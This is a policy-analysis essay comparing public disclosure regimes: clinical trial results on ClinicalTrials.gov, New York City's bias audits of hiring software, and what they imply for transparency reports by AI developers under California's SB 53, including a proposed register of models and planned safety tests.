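A 2007 US law requires sponsors, the organisations behind drug and device trials, to post the results of many of those trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the national register. Results are due one year after researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a detailed rule settled most of the question in 2017. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

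Sponsors record each trial's type, location and completion date in the register, so software can work out from public data which results are due and when. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, did this for the whole register as it stood on 16 September 2019. They started with 316,342 trials and removed those the rule didn't cover, those not yet due and 666 to which the register had granted a delay, which left 4,209 trials with results due.

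| Status of results in September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted on time | 1,722 | 41% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 23% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36% |

No comparable table can be made of factories that fail to report toxic releases. The table of trials is possible partly because the law makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their own entries. DeVito and colleagues point out that a sponsor whose trial looks overdue because of a wrong completion date has still broken the law, so it can't use the mistake as an excuse. The register keeps one field confidential for commercial reasons, and they left out any trial for which that field would have decided whether the law applied.

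Even a central register can mislead without clear rules about who must file. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials by British universities that had no results in the register in October 2020. Only four appeared to break US law, because the reporting duty didn't apply to the rest. The true number was probably higher, because the software used for the count didn't yet reflect a February 2020 federal court ruling that the duty also covered trials from 2007 to 2017.

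### Naming late sponsors

That software came from *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute. The institute built it because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, wasn't publishing compliance figures. The tracker lists overdue trials, ranks their sponsors and adds up the fines the FDA could have imposed, which can exceed $10,000 per trial per day.

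The total in possible fines reached $500 million within six months of the tracker's launch in February 2018, according to the Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker Milestones* (2018), and more than $4 billion by September 2019, according to Medical Xpress (2020). The FDA collected none of it. By May 2024, the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, arguing for stricter enforcement, had written that the agency had never fined a sponsor and had issued only five formal notices of noncompliance. After researchers obtained the agency's records, Craven (2021) reported in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* that the FDA had not contacted most sponsors in breach.

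Ben Goldacre, one of the researchers behind the tracker, had argued for public audits of trial reporting since at least 2015. The tracker's data allow a rough test of whether such audits work. DeVito and colleagues measured compliance every month from March 2018, just after the tracker began naming late sponsors. The share of trials that met the deadline rose until July 2018, then stayed flat through September 2019. Compliance might have been worse without the tracker, but naming sponsors wasn't enough to make most of them report on time.

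The figures for universities are more encouraging. CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance* describes two reviews by UAEM, which found that the share of unreported university trials fell from 30% in 2019 to 7% in 2021. The number of institutions with at least 80% of their trials registered and reported rose from 16 to 36. But UAEM had no comparison group of universities that nobody had criticised, and the number of trials counted more than tripled between the reviews. The legal duty to report was also still fairly new, so universities might have caught up without the publicity.

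After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and the US government, such as universities. Government-sponsored trials did worst, with 31% reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. This suggests that some late sponsors lacked staff who knew the procedure, which publicity alone wouldn't fix.

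The FDA has recently become more active. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers. By its own count, 29.6% of the trials that had to report had posted no results, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. DeVito and colleagues' equivalent figure for September 2019 was 36%, so reporting seems to have improved somewhat, but the counts aren't fully comparable. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), the FDA also contacted sponsors whose results hadn't passed the register's quality check, whereas DeVito and colleagues had counted such results as reported.

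In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). These two letters followed more than 2,200 reminders, so formal action against any given sponsor is still unlikely.

These figures do not measure whether the posted results are true. DeVito and colleagues checked only whether results were available, though they cite earlier research which found that results in the register were generally of high quality and often more complete than journal articles.

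Better evidence about false statements comes from a different FDA policy. When the agency declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why. Companies used to describe these letters to investors in their own words. In July 2025 the FDA began publishing them, and companies have since become more forthcoming about the agency's decisions, according to analysts cited by BioSpace. One of them, Ritu Baral of the investment bank TD Cowen, said drugmakers can no longer easily misrepresent a rejection because the letter would contradict them. This is the opinion of a few analysts, and no controlled study supports it. This kind of deterrence depends on the company knowing that readers can compare its account with an independent document, which a register doesn't provide by itself.

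### Hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The city keeps no central collection of the audits.

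The main results in an audit are impact ratios. If the software selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. By a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a low ratio still complies, although a rejected applicant could use that ratio in a lawsuit.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to look for these documents in the autumn of 2023, as if applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and often clicked through well over a dozen pages without finding anything. The researchers could confirm only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. They learned of two of the audits only when the campaign group Consumer Reports emailed the employers, so even trained searchers had missed documents that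 existed.

The search doesn't show that about 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other judgements. Two employers could use identical software, and the law might apply to just one of them. Only the employer knows how its managers use the scores. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

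An employer with no audit online might not use hiring software, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the audit where nobody looked. It might also have paid for an audit and decided to hide it. Outsiders can't tell which, a result Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but not those that had failed to, because nobody outside knew how many had to comply.

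The audits that employers did post were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Some said they had clients who paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then didn't post the audit. Wright and colleagues also describe one employer that took its audit down before their search began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

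Withholding an audit could cost an employer less than posting it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination case can cost much more. The missing audits are therefore likely to be worse than the posted ones, and averaging the posted ratios would make hiring software look fairer than it is.

### The city's search for violations

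New York relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. More than a year after the law took effect, the city had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, let alone how much it affected the decision.

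In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". Investigators phoned the city's hotline to ask about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

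Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took its list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell University, where the students had done their search, and the American Civil Liberties Union. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells help with such audits, so they have a reason to stress the risk of enforcement. The publications listed companies that had posted audits, so the city's review could find flaws in an audit but couldn't find an employer that had posted nothing. Without a register, the regulator faced much the same problem as the students.

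The difference between one problem and 17 also shows that a reviewer must examine the document, not just find it. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 companies that the department had mostly cleared, and questioned the auditors' independence, the data and the methods. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

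The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but refused to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It has since gained a new commissioner and 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) warned companies in November about the department's tougher approach and mentioned Local Law 144, but cited no case brought under that law.

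### What this means for SB 53

SB 53 adopts New York City's method of publication, but AI developers are easier to monitor than employers. Only a few companies are large enough to be subject to all of the act's duties. They publicize new models widely, so critics noticed within days that the card for Grok 4 was missing. Null compliance remains a problem with less prominent developers and smaller releases.

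| Disclosure | Where it appears | Can outsiders count missing reports? | What could expose a false number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | National inventory | Only partly, by comparing with earlier years | Air monitors |
| Drug trials | National register | Yes, in nearly all cases | The FDA's own findings |
| Hiring software | Employers' websites | No | An independent test of the software |
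| AI safety under SB 53 | Developers' websites | For major releases by well-known developers | An independent test of the model |

When an AI company updates a model and posts no transparency report, outsiders often can't tell whether it broke the law or decided that no report was due. The same problem arises with hiring software. A company has the most reason to decide that no report is due when its test results are bad.

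California could make it possible to count these cases by requiring developers to enter each model in a public register once its training passes the act's threshold. The model's release would then set the due date for its report. A developer that considered an update too minor to need a report would have to say so in the register, where critics could challenge the claim. Developers would object that entries reveal unreleased models to competitors. The state could keep each entry confidential until release and still have a dated record for later comparison.

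In the drug register, sponsors list the outcomes they plan to measure as well as the results, so readers can check whether any planned outcomes went unreported. An AI developer could likewise list its safety tests before running them. If it then left out the results of a test that had gone badly, readers would notice, whereas a system card shows only the tests the developer chose to include. Developers would need some freedom to change the list, because a test can turn out to be flawed or too easy, but they could record each change and the reason for it.

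A register wouldn't guarantee punctual reports. In September 2019, 59% of covered drug trials had missed their deadline, even though anyone could see that they had. Large AI developers get much more press attention than the average trial sponsor, and most already publish at or soon after launch. The register would probably make the most difference for developers and updates that journalists ignore.

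Such a register also would not expose a false test score. If a developer reported that a model had resisted 95% of attacks when the true figure was 71%, the entry would still look complete and on time. Outside evaluators can repeat such a test on a released model, but tests inside the company have no equivalent of the EPA's air monitors, which operate outside the factory fence without the owner's help.

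Government testers could fill part of this gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute already test some models before release, but the public often learns about their results from the developer's system card. If the two agencies published their findings separately, as the FDA now does with its rejection letters, developers would know that readers could check their accounts of the tests against the agencies'.
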